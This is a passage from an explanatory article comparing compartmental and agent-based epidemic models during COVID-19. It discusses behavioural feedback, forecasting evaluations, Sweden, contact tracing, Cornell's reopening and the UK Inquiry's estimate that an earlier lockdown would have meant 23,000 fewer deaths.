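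They reproduced the early rise in mobility by adding two more processes to the equations. In their model, people tire of staying at home as total deaths mount, but they also adopt lasting habits, such as wearing masks, that make each contact less risky. This explanation is plausible, but they devised it after seeing the data and presented it as a proof of concept. In *Intervention Fatigue is the Primary Cause of Strong Secondary Waves*, Rypdal, Bianchi and Rypdal (2020) also used fatigue to explain Europe's second wave. They added a social response with just three parameters to the SIR model.

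The one-line feedback therefore reproduces the broad course of an epidemic through a mechanism that is partly wrong. This may not matter much to a forecaster, provided the errors are small over the forecast period.

### Twenty weeks ahead

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, tested the feedback on forecasts of up to 20 weeks, whereas most comparisons cover one to four. They began with 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths that 61 models had submitted to the US Forecast Hub between April 2020 and March 2021. Models without any transmission mechanism did better than ordinary compartmental models up to four or five weeks ahead, and worse beyond that. Compartmental models that reset their numbers of infected people to match the latest data before each forecast were the best group at both short and long range. The hub had only two models that simulated individuals,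 and just one of those forecast deaths, so the study could not test whether simulating individuals improves forecasts.

They then built a deliberately crude model called SEIRb. It has four disease states for each US state or territory and no age groups, hospitals, travel, vaccines or variants. Its transmission rate is

β = β0 × w/(1 + α × f)^γ

where w is an adjustment for the weather, f is the recent death rate as people perceive it, and α and γ set the strength of the response. (This γ is not the recovery rate.) With γ = 1 and no weather effect, this is the feedback equation again. Perceived risk lags behind actual deaths, and the lag can differ between rising and falling deaths, since people may take up precautions faster than they drop them.

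Rahmandad and colleagues used SEIRb to make retrospective forecasts of deaths in 53 states and territories, starting from each of 46 Sundays between May 2020 and March 2021 and using only data up to the day before. It was more accurate than the median of all the models, ranking in the top ten at short range and second beyond five weeks. Without the behavioural feedback, it did worse than the median and most of the individual models. Resetting the numbers of infected people helped only for about the first eight weeks.

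One of the two best long-range models came from IHME, whose early curve-fitting had drawn heavy criticism. By then IHME had switched to a model with a transmission mechanism. Its most likely scenario assumed that restrictions would return whenever projected deaths passed 8 per million a day, which is also a feedback, though an abrupt one.

The feedback also helps explain why a forecast that repeats the latest death count is so hard to beat. If caution keeps pulling R back towards one, deaths next month will often be close to deaths today. Rahmandad and colleagues found that the best models beat this rule at every forecast length, but their lead stopped growing after about 12 weeks.

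These results have important limits. SEIRb was designed with the knowledge that the United States had gone through repeated waves. The comparison scored single numbers rather than ranges, and it ended before the Delta variant and before vaccination had changed the course of deaths. Few teams submitted forecasts for more than 12 weeks ahead, so a high rank among them means little. The comparison of SEIRb with and without feedback is more convincing than its rank, because hindsight helped both versions in most respects other than feedback.

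### Similar accuracy, different R0

A modeller who wants to include behaviour can either measure it or calculate it. *Comparative Evaluation of Behavioral-Epidemic Models Using COVID-19 Data*, a November 2024 preprint by Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, compared three ways of including behaviour in models of the first wave in eight cities and the South African province of Gauteng. All three models had the same SEIR structure with ten age groups.

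The mobility model scales contacts by the square of people's movement, so a 50% fall in movement cuts contacts to a quarter. In the cautious-group model, susceptible people join a more careful group as reported deaths rise and leave it later. The feedback model lowers everyone's risk of infection according to recent and total deaths, much like the equation above. Gozzi and colleagues repeatedly fitted each model to the weekly deaths so far and forecast the next four weeks. The table gives the median weighted interval score relative to a forecast of no change, where a score below 1 is better than that forecast. It also gives the median estimates of R0 for two cities from fitting the whole first wave.

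| | Relative error | R0, London | R0, Santiago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility data | 0.67 | 2.54 | 4.20 |
| Cautious group | 0.64 | 2.77 | 1.87 |
| Feedback on deaths | 0.83 | 2.38 | 1.77 |

The cautious-group model had a slight lead overall, although the mobility model used data on how much people had actually moved. Those data end on the day of the forecast, and the mobility model then assumes that movement stays the same. Phone data were also misleading in Bogotá and Gauteng, where people cut their movements early because of the global emergency. The mobility model therefore had the epidemic turning around in March or April 2020, when cases and deaths were still to rise. It still gave the best median forecasts in six of the nine places, including London and New York.

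The three models agree on R0 in London but not in Santiago, where the simple formula gives a herd immunity threshold of 76% for the mobility model and 44% for the feedback model. Good forecasts don't show which is right, because a higher R0 with more caution fits the same deaths, just as a higher R0 with a more effective lockdown did in the earlier SEIR example. Gozzi and colleagues therefore advise reading such estimates as products of the model rather than properties of the virus. Their comparison is also limited because it used death counts with later corrections, covered only the first wave, and did not separate voluntary caution from obedience to rules.

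Leaving behaviour out altogether biases the estimate of R0 downward. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted an SEIR-type model, with and without behavioural feedback, to deaths in 19 US states and Washington, DC, from March to July 2020. In all 20 places, adding feedback raised the estimate of R0, typically by 1.26, but lowered the estimated final size of the epidemic, typically by three percentage points. Without feedback, the model fits the whole wave with a single, moderate transmission rate, whereas with feedback, transmission can start high and then fall as people become careful.

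To check that the bias did not come from bad data, Pant and colleagues generated artificial epidemics with a known R0 and a known response to deaths. The model without feedback underestimated R0 every time, and by more when the response was stronger. On the real data, the feedback model fitted better in 18 of the 20 places, though it had an extra parameter. One of the two exceptions was New York, where deaths rose and fell almost symmetrically even though people had plainly changed their behaviour. The selection of places also left out states where deaths stayed on a plateau, which are among the most interesting cases for this theory.

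### Sweden

Sweden is a good test of whether behaviour or the type of model was the problem, because it had few compulsory restrictions and an agent-based projection that was very different from the outcome. *Intervention strategies against COVID-19 and their estimated impact on Swedish healthcare capacity* (Gardner, Willem and colleagues, April 2020) adapted Imperial's approach and, like Report 9, did not include people becoming more cautious as deaths rose. Under Sweden's policy at the time, the simulation projected a median of 96,000 deaths and a peak in May when patients would need over 40 times the pre-pandemic number of intensive care beds.

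Sweden had recorded about 5,500 deaths by the end of June. Hospitals roughly doubled their intensive care beds and did not run out. Sweden largely kept the policy that the projection was meant to describe, so the projection can be compared with these outcomes.

The feedback equation comes much closer. Seven deaths per million a day is about 72 a day in a country of 10.3 million, or some 7,000 over a hundred days. The value k = 0.2 is an illustration, not an estimate for Sweden, so the match shows only that a plausible amount of caution could account for a gap this large. Two of the same researchers, Kamerlin and Kasson, reached a similar conclusion in a follow-up later in 2020, which also simulated individuals. Their model best reproduced Swedish deaths when large parts of the population isolated themselves voluntarily, so agent-based models could get Sweden right if they included this behaviour.

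But voluntary behaviour cannot explain the whole gap. If every Swede had caught the virus, Report 9's fatality rate of 0.9% would have given 93,000 deaths, fewer than the projection's 96,000. The projection must therefore have overestimated both the number of people who would catch the virus and the share of patients who would die. Even the strictest measures in the projection cut deaths only about threefold, to several times the real number. Some of the caution was also compulsory, since Sweden banned gatherings of more than 50 people, stopped visits to nursing homes, and moved universities and upper secondary schools to distance teaching. Differences in how many contacts people had may also have slowed the epidemic.

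Sweden's outcome also doesn't show that voluntary caution works as well as rules. By the summer, its death rate was about five times that of Denmark and more than ten times that of Norway, which had both locked down early. A second wave followed in the winter, as the feedback model would predict.

### Who is afraid, and of what?

The feedback equation assumes that everyone responds to the daily death count in the same way. The best argument for agents is that people differ in what they can do and what they hear. A retired couple can stay at home for months but a bus driver can't, and a nurse hears about the epidemic from different people than a student does.

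Some differences in behaviour fit into compartments. Sharbayta, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of human behavioral adaptation stratified by immune status on COVID-19*, built a model of South Korea with 17 compartments, in which people with some immunity respond less to news about the virus than people with none when deciding whether to get tested or vaccinated. The simulated peak would have been 33% lower if the partly immune group had responded as strongly as everyone else, and 57% higher if that group had paid attention mainly to how severe the disease was instead of how common it was. Two groups are easy to handle this way, but adding income, occupation and family would multiply the compartments.

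Networks are harder to represent with equations, and agent-based modelling has produced a new result in this area. *Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model* describes a simulation of 322 million Americans in which both disease and fear spread. Agents can catch fear from people they meet or from local news media, which spread alarm when infections are high and reassurance when they fall. Frightened agents may stay at home or take precautions such as wearing masks.

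When fear passed only from person to person, all 25 combinations of behaviour in the main experiment produced a single wave, and a finer search found two waves only within a very narrow range. When the media were included, most combinations produced two waves. The proposed explanation is that repeated waves require fear to spread faster than the disease and then fade faster, which happens with news but not with personal contact, which is too slow. In one simulation with media, the larger peak came first in Washington but second in Texas and Colorado.

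This helps to show when the one-line equation is good enough. The equation assumes that everyone hears the same news at once, which is roughly true of a national death count on television. It would work less well where people judge the danger by whether their neighbours are ill. The simulation does not show which of these describes Americans, because the experiments covered the whole range from no response to a complete one.

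*ABM-SIRTEM* (Paul, Williams and colleagues, 2026) includes work and income. Its agents are essential workers, remote workers or people who must meet others to earn money. Each agent's welfare combines income, the pleasure of company and the risk of infection. Agents imitate those with higher welfare who have the same kind of job and the same state of health. If those who ignore the rules have higher welfare, compliance in that group falls. A restaurant worker can therefore come to ignore restrictions that do little harm to an office worker.

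Only the agents' average compliance then enters a compartmental model, which calculates the spread of the disease. This saves computing time but loses the link between who takes risks and who gets infected. Paul and colleagues calibrated the combined model to positive and negative test counts from four US states. They also fitted a transmission rate that changes over time, which can make up for errors in the compliance rules. A good match to the test counts would therefore not show that people imitate their better-off colleagues.

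### Agents that learn or reason

Modellers can let an agent learn its behaviour by trial and error instead of writing rules for it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a higher reward. *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* (Rakhshandehroo and Coombs, 2025) placed one learning agent among simulated people who do not learn, let it choose where to move and how strictly to follow precautions, and compared five ways of rewarding it. The choice of reward greatly changed how the agent behaved and how long it avoided infection, so the modeller still has to guess, but about the reward rather than the rules. With every reward that worked, the agent learned to follow precautions fully. This is as expected, since the rewards aimed to keep it uninfected, but it poorly describes people who also want to see their friends.

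Language models offer another way to avoid writing rules for behaviour. In *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2023), Williams, Hosseinichimeh and colleagues simulated a small town and had ChatGPT decide each day whether each resident would stay at home. Residents tended to stay in when they felt ill, and healthy residents did too when they were also given news of rising cases. The town went through several waves, much as in the feedback equation. But the town and its virus were invented, so the simulated decisions could not be checked against real ones. ChatGPT's training data also includes many accounts of how people behaved in the pandemic, so it may reproduce that behaviour without being able to predict how people would respond to a different disease.

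Producing waves is a weak test of these agents, because an SEIR model can do it with one extra term. A better test would compare the agents' decisions with those of real people, using data that played no part in building or tuning the model. Such checks have long been rare. Gozzi and colleagues cite a review of studies from 2010 to 2015, in which only about 15% used data to set or test their behavioural mechanisms. Better data now exist. The CoMix survey, which Bagaforo and colleagues describe, asked people about their contacts repeatedly from 2020 to 2022. A modeller could calibrate agents on the first year of the survey, then check whether the same age groups cut their contacts in the same months of the second year in the simulation as in the data.

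## Which decisions need simulated individuals?

Simulated individuals are most useful when a measure depends on who met whom. Contact tracers look for the people a particular case has met, household quarantine keeps a particular family at home, and ring vaccination is given to the contacts of a case and to their contacts. A compartmental model counts infected people but does not record which of them live together. That information is rarely needed for measures that apply to everybody, or to everybody of a certain age, and simpler models guided some of the best documented decisions of 2020.

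### One positive test

Suppose a mother who lives with her husband and two children under ten tests positive four days after becoming infectious. Covasim's default daily risk of infection is 5% for an adult in the household and 1.7% for a young child, so the chance that she has infected her husband is 1 − 0.95^4, or 19%, and the chance for each child is 7%. Tracers who quarantine all three will find 0.32 infected people on average. If they quarantined three people picked at random in a town where 0.5% are infected, they would find 0.015, about a twentieth as many.

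An SEIR model cannot calculate the 0.32, but the modeller can enter it by hand, so that each positive test moves 0.32 infected people into quarantine. If a new policy delivers test results two days sooner, the mother has had only two days to infect her family, and tracers find 0.16 infected people instead of 0.32. The modeller would need a new number for every testing policy, whereas an agent-based model would calculate each one.

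A compartmental model can represent household quarantine by counting families instead of people. If each person can be susceptible, exposed, infectious without symptoms, infectious with symptoms, or recovered, then two adults have 15 possible combinations of states and so do two children, which makes 225 kinds of four-person family. Each family is also either out of quarantine or on one of its 14 days, so the model needs 225 × 15 = 3,375 compartments. Other family sizes need more, but a laptop can solve thousands of equations, so household quarantine by itself does not require agents.

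This scheme becomes impractical if tracers also send home the classmates of an infected child, because the model then has to track which families share a class. Thirty families with 225 possible states each have about 10^39 combinations, even if their order doesn't matter. An agent-based program avoids listing the combinations by storing a disease state, a household number, a class or workplace number, and the date when any quarantine ends for each person. A town of a million people needs four million numbers. When a child tests positive, the program looks up everyone with the same class number.

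Rotas raise a similar problem. Some schools split each class in half and taught the halves in alternate weeks, so that a pupil infected on a Thursday would usually become infectious during the week at home. A compartmental model can represent this with two groups of pupils. But siblings in different halves can pass the virus from one half to the other at home, and a modeller who wants to estimate how much it helps to keep siblings in the same half needs to know which pupils are siblings.

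For decisions about care homes, representing each home separately matters more than simulating everyone in the country. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, fitted a compartmental model to England with extra groups for care home residents and staff. They estimated that 30% of residents caught the virus in 2020, compared with 6% of people over 80 living elsewhere. Their model treats all care home residents in a region as one group, so the 30% could mean a few cases in every home or devastating outbreaks in a third of them. A health department deciding where to send tests needs to know which. Models had a similar problem with hospitals. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, criticise British models for leaving out infections caught in hospital, which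 at their peak accounted for around 60% of serious Covid-19 in Scotland.

### Tracing in Seattle, Britain and Boston

In *Controlling COVID-19 via test-trace-quarantine* (2021), Kerr, Mistry and colleagues calibrated Covasim to the Seattle area from January to June 2020. They then simulated whether people could return to work and normal social life if the authorities tested people with symptoms and quarantined their contacts. With schools closed and many people wearing masks, high but achievable levels of testing and tracing were enough. Mobility rose that summer, tracing expanded, and the epidemic stayed under control until September, which the team counted as validation. By November, cases there were climbing fast enough for the state to bring back restrictions. The autumn wave does not contradict the simulation, because the simulated success depended on fast test results, high tracing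 rates and good compliance, but having that many conditions also makes the projection hard to prove wrong.

Another Covasim study, by Panovska-Griffiths, Kerr and colleagues in 2020, modelled the reopening of British schools. If tracers reached 68% of contacts, preventing a second wave would require testing 75% of people with symptoms if schools opened full time, or 65% with a part-time rota. If tracers reached only 40%, those figures rose to 87% and 75%. With less testing and tracing than that, full-time schooling would lead to a second wave that peaked in December and was at least twice the size of the first. Schools reopened full time in September, and a large second wave peaked around the turn of the year. The similar timing is weak evidence for the model, because the projection included neither the Alpha variant nor the November lockdown, which pushed the epidemic in opposite directions.

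Contact-tracing apps depend even more on which people meet, because an app records a meeting only if both people have it. Under random mixing, the share of meetings covered is the square of the share of people using the app. If 56% use it, it covers 31% of meetings, and if 28% use it, it covers only 8%. The real figure is higher if families and colleagues install the app together, and a model with a contact network can represent this pattern.

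The 56% comes from OpenABM-Covid19, an agent-based model by Hinch, Probert and colleagues at the University of Oxford. It simulates a million agents with fixed households, regular contacts at work or school, and random daily encounters. In April 2020 the team advised the National Health Service that an app could suppress the epidemic if 56% of the population used it, or 80% of smartphone owners. The simulations had shown no minimum uptake below which an app would be useless, but many news reports treated 56% as one. In a later study of three counties in Washington State, Abueg, Hinch and colleagues used the same model to estimate that 15% uptake would cut infections by about 8%.

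Data from the real app confirmed that moderate uptake helps. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) found that about 28% of people in England and Wales used it regularly in its first three months. About 6% of the people it notified later developed symptoms and tested positive, much the same as for contacts whom human tracers reached. From these figures, the researchers estimated that the app had prevented 284,000 cases. A statistical comparison of neighbouring districts with high and low uptake gave an estimate of 594,000. The lower figure seems safer, since people in districts with high uptake may also have been more careful in other ways.

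*Modelling the impact of testing, contact tracing and household quarantine on second waves of COVID-19* (Aleta, Martín-Corral and colleagues, 2020) used phone location data and the census to build a contact network for Boston. The network linked about 85,000 agents through homes, schools, workplaces and other places they visited. In the simulation, the health service detected half of symptomatic infections within about two days of the first symptoms. If tracers then found 40% of the contacts and quarantined their whole households, Boston could reopen without overwhelming its hospitals.

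American tracers did not come close to this. Lash, Moonan and colleagues (2021) studied 14 US health agencies in the second half of 2020 and found that two out of three people with Covid-19 either could not be reached or named no contacts. The Boston model could calculate the effect of tracing 40% of contacts, but researchers needed a survey of tracers to find out whether 40% was realistic.

### Australia and elimination

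In *Modelling transmission and control of the COVID-19 pandemic in Australia*, Chang, Harding and colleagues (2020) simulated 24 million Australians, work that social scientists criticised that March. They found a clear threshold: social distancing would fail if 70% of people complied, but would control the disease in 13 to 14 weeks if 90% did. Australia locked down and had few cases by May. An SEIR model also has a threshold like this, so finding one doesn't require agents.

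A few months later, the state of Victoria faced a question better suited to simulation. It was trying to eliminate the virus during a second wave and had to decide how far cases should fall before it reopened. The government drew on an agent-based model from the University of Melbourne. In most runs, reopening at 25 cases a day led to another lockdown by Christmas. The roadmap of September 2020 therefore required a two-week average below five cases a day and fewer than five cases from an unknown source. Victoria reopened in late October and then had no locally acquired cases for about two months.

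Deterministic equations would have been the wrong tool with so few cases, but a branching process could have given a rough answer. The agents made it easier to include the rules the state was planning to lift. Nobody can tell from the outcome whether Victoria could safely have reopened at ten cases a day and spared Melbourne some weeks of lockdown.

### Tracing without a population

In February 2020, Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues published *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, an influential early study of contact tracing. It used a branching process that followed only infected people instead of simulating a whole population. For each new case, the model drew a random number of potential secondary cases and a random time for each infection. Tracers found each of these people with a fixed probability, and anyone they found went into isolation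 as soon as symptoms began. An outbreak counted as controlled if it ended within 12 weeks without exceeding 5,000 cases.

With an R0 of 1.5, tracing fewer than half of all contacts was usually enough to control an outbreak. With an R0 of 2.5, controlling most outbreaks required tracing more than 70% of contacts, and with an R0 of 3.5, more than 90%. Control was much harder when outbreaks started with 40 cases instead of five, or when people transmitted the virus before they had symptoms. The study's baseline assumptions were optimistic, since isolation worked perfectly and every case developed symptoms. Even so, its finding that transmission before symptoms was the main obstacle to control was correct.

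A branching process is enough at this early stage, but it cannot explain why tracers find a given share of contacts. Kucharski, Klepac and colleagues partly addressed this later in 2020 with an intermediate method. They took individual contact reports from the BBC Pandemic project, assumed each person was infected, and calculated how many onward infections each policy would prevent. Self-isolation with household quarantine reduced transmission by 37%. Adding manual tracing of all contacts raised the reduction to 64%, while adding app-based tracing instead raised it to 47%. The method needs real people's contacts but no simulated epidemic, so it can compare tracing policies at the start of an outbreak. It cannot show what happens later, when many of those contacts are already immune.

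### Cornell's reopening

In summer 2020, Cornell University decided to bring its students back, based largely on a compartmental model. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* (Frazier, Cashore and colleagues, 2022) describes the model and what happened next. It was a stochastic SEIR model with separate compartments for each of several groups of students and employees. The main proposal was to test undergraduates twice a week, whether or not they felt ill.

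The team knew that it could not predict the number of infections. Its central estimate was about 250, but varying any one of several inputs over its plausible range could change the result by more than 500. The team therefore asked whether testing would keep the epidemic small under almost any plausible set of inputs. In the simulations, testing twice a week kept infections below 1,000 in all but the most pessimistic cases, and more frequent testing could control most of those. The university could also shut the campus if cases rose too fast.

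The most persuasive argument for reopening was that teaching online would probably lead to more infections. Many students had already signed leases in Ithaca and planned to come even if teaching was online, and the university would have had less power to make them get tested for Covid. The team simulated both options with 200 sets of inputs. Online teaching led to more infections in nearly all of them, and in the exceptions the difference was small.

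Three quarters of the students returned. Fewer than 250 people at Cornell caught the virus that autumn, close to the central estimate, though Frazier and colleagues call the match accidental. Over the whole academic year there were fewer than 1,044 infections. The team had missed that members of fraternities, sororities and sports teams would spread the virus much more than other students. Testing them more often from the start would have been more efficient. In late August 2021, with the Delta variant spreading and nearly all students vaccinated, the plan made over the summer proved too weak, and Cornell had to add tests and contact tracers.

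Agents would probably have changed little in the first decision, because testing everybody twice a week works regardless of who met whom. The model was weaker on tracing. It counted people in groups, so it could only move an average number of contacts into quarantine for each case, and it did not trace the contacts of those contacts. When Cornell tested its most sociable students more often in spring 2021, tracers found fewer infections per case, probably because they were now reaching people who had not yet infected many others. This is the same effect as in the family above, and it means a tracing yield measured under one testing policy is wrong for another.

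### Only one policy ever happens

Cornell can compare its projected infections with the real ones, but it will never know how many infections online teaching would have caused. Every scenario projection has this problem. Even an accurate projection for the policy carried out doesn't test the projected difference between the policies, which the decision was about.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub found a partial solution. From December 2020 it asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead under the same written assumptions, such as how quickly people would get vaccinated. Evaluators could later check which assumptions had come close to reality and score the projections for those weeks. The projections went to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and helped inform decisions about when to offer vaccines to children and boosters to adults,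 according to Penn State's *Many models are better than one for COVID-19 scenario projections, study finds* (2023).

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) examined nearly 1.8 million of these projections in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. On average, the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks before an unexpected new variant made them invalid. While the assumptions held, the combined projection was consistently more reliable than any single model, and its ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should.

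Unlike most forecasting hubs, the Scenario Modeling Hub combined its models by averaging their probabilities, a method called a linear opinion pool. If one team expects 400 to 600 deaths and another expects 900 to 1,100, averaging the ends of the ranges gives 650 to 850, which neither team expects. Averaging the probabilities gives a range of roughly 400 to 1,100, which preserves the teams' disagreement. Preserving it is sensible for projections months ahead, where the teams' different assumptions are a large part of the uncertainty.

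Scoring projections this way shows that the models describe the epidemic well when given the right assumptions, but it does not test whether they estimate a policy's effect correctly. A model could match the epidemic under the fast vaccination that actually occurred and still be wrong about how many more people would have died if vaccination had been slow.

### The 23,000 deaths

This problem made the news in Britain on 20 November 2025, when the UK Covid-19 Inquiry announced its findings on political decisions (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have come a week earlier, and that modelling showed this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. In the report's summary, the Inquiry used stronger wording, writing that modelling had "established" a 48% reduction.

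Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London produced the figure with a compartmental model, not a descendant of the agent-based model in Report 9. They fitted the model to deaths, hospital data and antibody surveys in seven regions, then simulated the first lockdown starting a week earlier. Deaths in the first wave fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). That is 23,000 fewer deaths, with a range of about 10,000 to 33,000. They also warned that an earlier lockdown could lead to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures came earlier too, so the 23,000 is not an estimate of lives saved over the whole pandemic.

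In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation told the Inquiry in a letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that "established" overstated the figure's certainty. Its more damaging objection was that the summary credited the whole effect to the lockdown. Neil Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the simulation moved both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March, such as working from home, a week earlier.

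A simpler study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022), shows how much this could matter. It uses growth rates alone, without compartments, and estimates that confirmed cases in England grew by about 21% a day at first and 6% a day under the voluntary measures, then shrank by 4% a day under lockdown. Starting both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier removes seven days of 21% growth, which makes the epidemic 3.8 times smaller (1.21^7 ≈ 3.8). That is a reduction of 74%, or about 34,000 deaths. Moving only the lockdown removes a week of 6% growth instead, and the same rates then imply a reduction in cases of roughly 40%.

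Arnold and colleagues cite two other estimates for a week's delay, of 28,000 and 30,000 deaths. The agreement between the estimates gives them only limited support, because all the calculations assume that the same measures would have worked equally well a week earlier. People might have complied less when fewer deaths had been reported.

Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, had already criticised the model itself. They rebuilt it, with its 684 compartments for each region, and objected to how it represented changes in people's contacts. The original model represented transmission over time as a series of straight lines whose slope could change on only 12 dates, most of them dates of government measures. Wood and Wit replaced the lines with a flexible curve and corrected two time delays. In their version, infections were probably already falling some days before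 the lockdown. They concluded that the original model gave no sound basis for estimating deaths under a different lockdown date.

In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Simon Wood reached a similar result without a transmission model, by working backwards from the dates of deaths to the dates of infection. He cautions that this does not prove infections peaked before the lockdown, and that no available analysis can settle what would have happened without one. Arnold and colleagues found cases still growing under the voluntary measures, but they relied on positive tests, which Wood and colleagues distrust as a guide to infections because who gets tested changes over time.

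If Wood is right, the voluntary measures did more and the lockdown less than the Inquiry believed. Acting a week earlier could still have saved many thousands of lives, because the simulation moved the voluntary measures earlier too. So 23,000 may be a fair estimate of the lives that acting sooner would have saved, but it shouldn't be credited to the compulsory lockdown alone.

In the Inquiry's published reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted that "established" was too definitive and noted that the wording in the main report was only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He added that the paper by Knock and colleagues had not made clear that the voluntary measures were moved as well. He defended the conclusion because it rested on all the evidence, in which there was a consensus for locking down a week earlier. In Johnston (2026), *Covid inquiry under fire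 after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, two other critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact.

An agent-based model would not have resolved the dispute, because it too would have needed an assumption about how people would have behaved if a lockdown had begun on 16 March.

### What agencies use now

Public health agencies use both kinds of model. The UK government's *Chapter 5*, part of an official technical report on the pandemic, lists the plan for leaving lockdown in spring 2021 among the decisions that modelling informed. Imperial, Warwick and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine produced the main projections for that plan, all using compartmental models. Imperial had moved away from its simulation of individuals because by then it needed to refit a model to new data every few weeks.

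The CDC's forecasting centre uses statistical methods to estimate each week whether infections are growing, and has also been developing ixa, a toolkit for building agent-based models. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control runs a scenario hub, RespiCompass, alongside its forecasting hub. The Institute for Disease Modeling, which made Covasim, now develops Starsim, a general framework for agent-based models of several diseases. Even so, the institute recommends a simple model wherever one gives decent results, and agent-based models for problems such as contact tracing, complex contact networks and people with two infections at once, such as HIV and tuberculosis.

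Ready-made software makes agent-based models easier to use, but it does not provide the data they need. Van Kleef, Van Bortel and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling practices, data provisioning, sharing and dissemination needs for pandemic decision-making*, surveyed modellers at 11 European institutions about 66 pieces of pandemic work. Case records were widely available in near-real time, but surveys of contacts and behaviour, the data an agent-based model of tracing or quarantine needs most, often were not.

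The table matches common decisions with the simplest model that can inform them.

| Decision | Simplest adequate model |
|---|---|
| How many hospital beds to staff next week | Several statistical or SEIR forecasts, combined |
| Which age groups to vaccinate first | SEIR with age groups |
| How often to test everyone on a campus | SEIR with social groups and chance |
| Whether tracing can stop the first few cases | Branching process |
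| Whether to quarantine households | Equations that count households, or simulated families |
| Which care homes to test | Small random model of each home |
| When to start a lockdown | Growth rates or SEIR, with stated assumptions about behaviour |
| How to trace through homes, schools and workplaces | Agent-based |
| Whether a tracing app will work at a given uptake | Agent-based, if users cluster |
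| How to arrange school rotas around siblings | Agent-based |
| Whom to include in ring vaccination | Agent-based, or another model with a contact network |

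## Which kind of model is easier to understand and check?

A simple compartmental model is easier to understand and check than an agent-based one, but it loses much of that advantage as it grows to hundreds of compartments. People who call a model interpretable may mean that they can read and judge each assumption, that they can tell why the model produced a result, or that an outsider can reproduce the result. The rules of an agent-based model are often easy to read, but its results are hard to explain. Reproducing a result depends mostly on whether the modellers publish their code and data.

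### Reading the assumptions

An agent-based model might contain the rule that a child who tests positive stays at home for ten days. A parent or teacher can judge whether that is realistic, because it describes something people do. Nobody can directly observe the SIR model's transmission rate, β. In *Epidemiological models and COVID-19*, the philosophers Iranzo and Pérez-González (2021) break β down into the number of contacts an infected person has each day and the chance of transmission per contact.

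The plain SIR model combines the number of contacts and the risk of infection per contact in a single parameter, β. In the town from the first section, β = 0.48 could mean twelve contacts a day with a 4% chance of infection each, or six with an 8% chance. If β then falls by half, people may have halved their contacts or put on masks that halve the risk of each contact, and the epidemic curve looks the same either way. Reopening offices and pubs would push β back up if people had cut their contacts, but not if masks caused the fall, because there would be no lost contacts to restore. A modeller can separate contacts from the risk per contact with a contact matrix, as Davies and colleagues did, so this is a weakness of the plain SIR model more than of compartmental models in general.

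Agent-based rules are easy to read individually, but a model can have a great many. Iranzo and Pérez-González describe a 2020 model of France by Nicolas Hoertel and colleagues, with 500,000 agents and 194 parameters. Of these, 140 describe individuals, 33 their social contacts and 21 the virus. A parameter like "shopping trips per week" is easy to understand, but the team had no data on it, or on how often people met their friends, so it had to assume values. To test how much these assumptions mattered, the team raised and lowered each parameter by 20%. Changing one parameter at a time can miss errors that compound. If five parameters that multiply together are each 20% too high, their product is about 2.5 times the correct value.

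Some assumptions also appear only in the program. CovidSim was so hard for outsiders to read that experts classified it in different ways. Shen and colleagues first took it for a set of SIR equations. Horner and Symons, in *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling* (2020), call it a complicated variant of the SIR family, and the philosopher Igor Douven calls it partly agent-based.

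### Explaining a result

In the SIR model, infections peak only because the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0. In an agent-based simulation, infections might start to fall because many households have run out of susceptible members, because contact tracers have caught up, because schools have closed, or by chance. The program can record who infected whom, so a researcher can follow any chain of infection. But a list of 50 million infections doesn't show what would have happened if the schools had stayed open. To find out, the researcher has to rerun the simulation with the schools open and everything else unchanged.

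Iranzo and Pérez-González find it somewhat paradoxical that agent-based modellers want to show how individual behaviour produces an epidemic, yet in the most detailed models it may be impossible to tell which behaviour mattered.

Running the simulation again doesn't always show how much each measure contributed, either. Suppose R0 is 2.4 and two measures, masks and distancing, each cut transmission by 40%. In the SIR model, masks alone reduce the final size from 88% of the population to 54%. With both measures there is no epidemic, because the reproduction number falls to 2.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.86, which is below one. Masks therefore spare 34% of the population if used alone, and 54% if people are already distancing. The reason for the difference is easy to see in the SIR model. In an agent-based model, measures can also overlap, so the modeller can't just multiply their effects. Closing a school,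 for example, does little for a pupil who is already in quarantine. Report 9's five measures allow 32 combinations, and running each one ten times would take 320 simulations.

An explanation can therefore come months after the result. Report 9 found in March 2020 that closing schools could increase deaths, but Rice and colleagues did not explain why until October.

Large compartmental models are hard to explain too. Knock and colleagues' model has 684 compartments per region, and nobody can tell by looking at them why an earlier lockdown halved deaths in the simulation. But solving equations usually takes much less computing time than simulating individuals, so compartmental models are easier to experiment with.

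### Prediction, explanation and intervention

Iranzo and Pérez-González compare what the two kinds of model can do in principle for three purposes, not how well particular models did in the pandemic.

They favour compartmental models for prediction early in an epidemic, when data are scarce, because these models need only a few inputs. They favour agent-based models for local predictions when good data exist. Agent-based models as a class did no better than others in the forecasting hubs, so there is little support there for the second preference.

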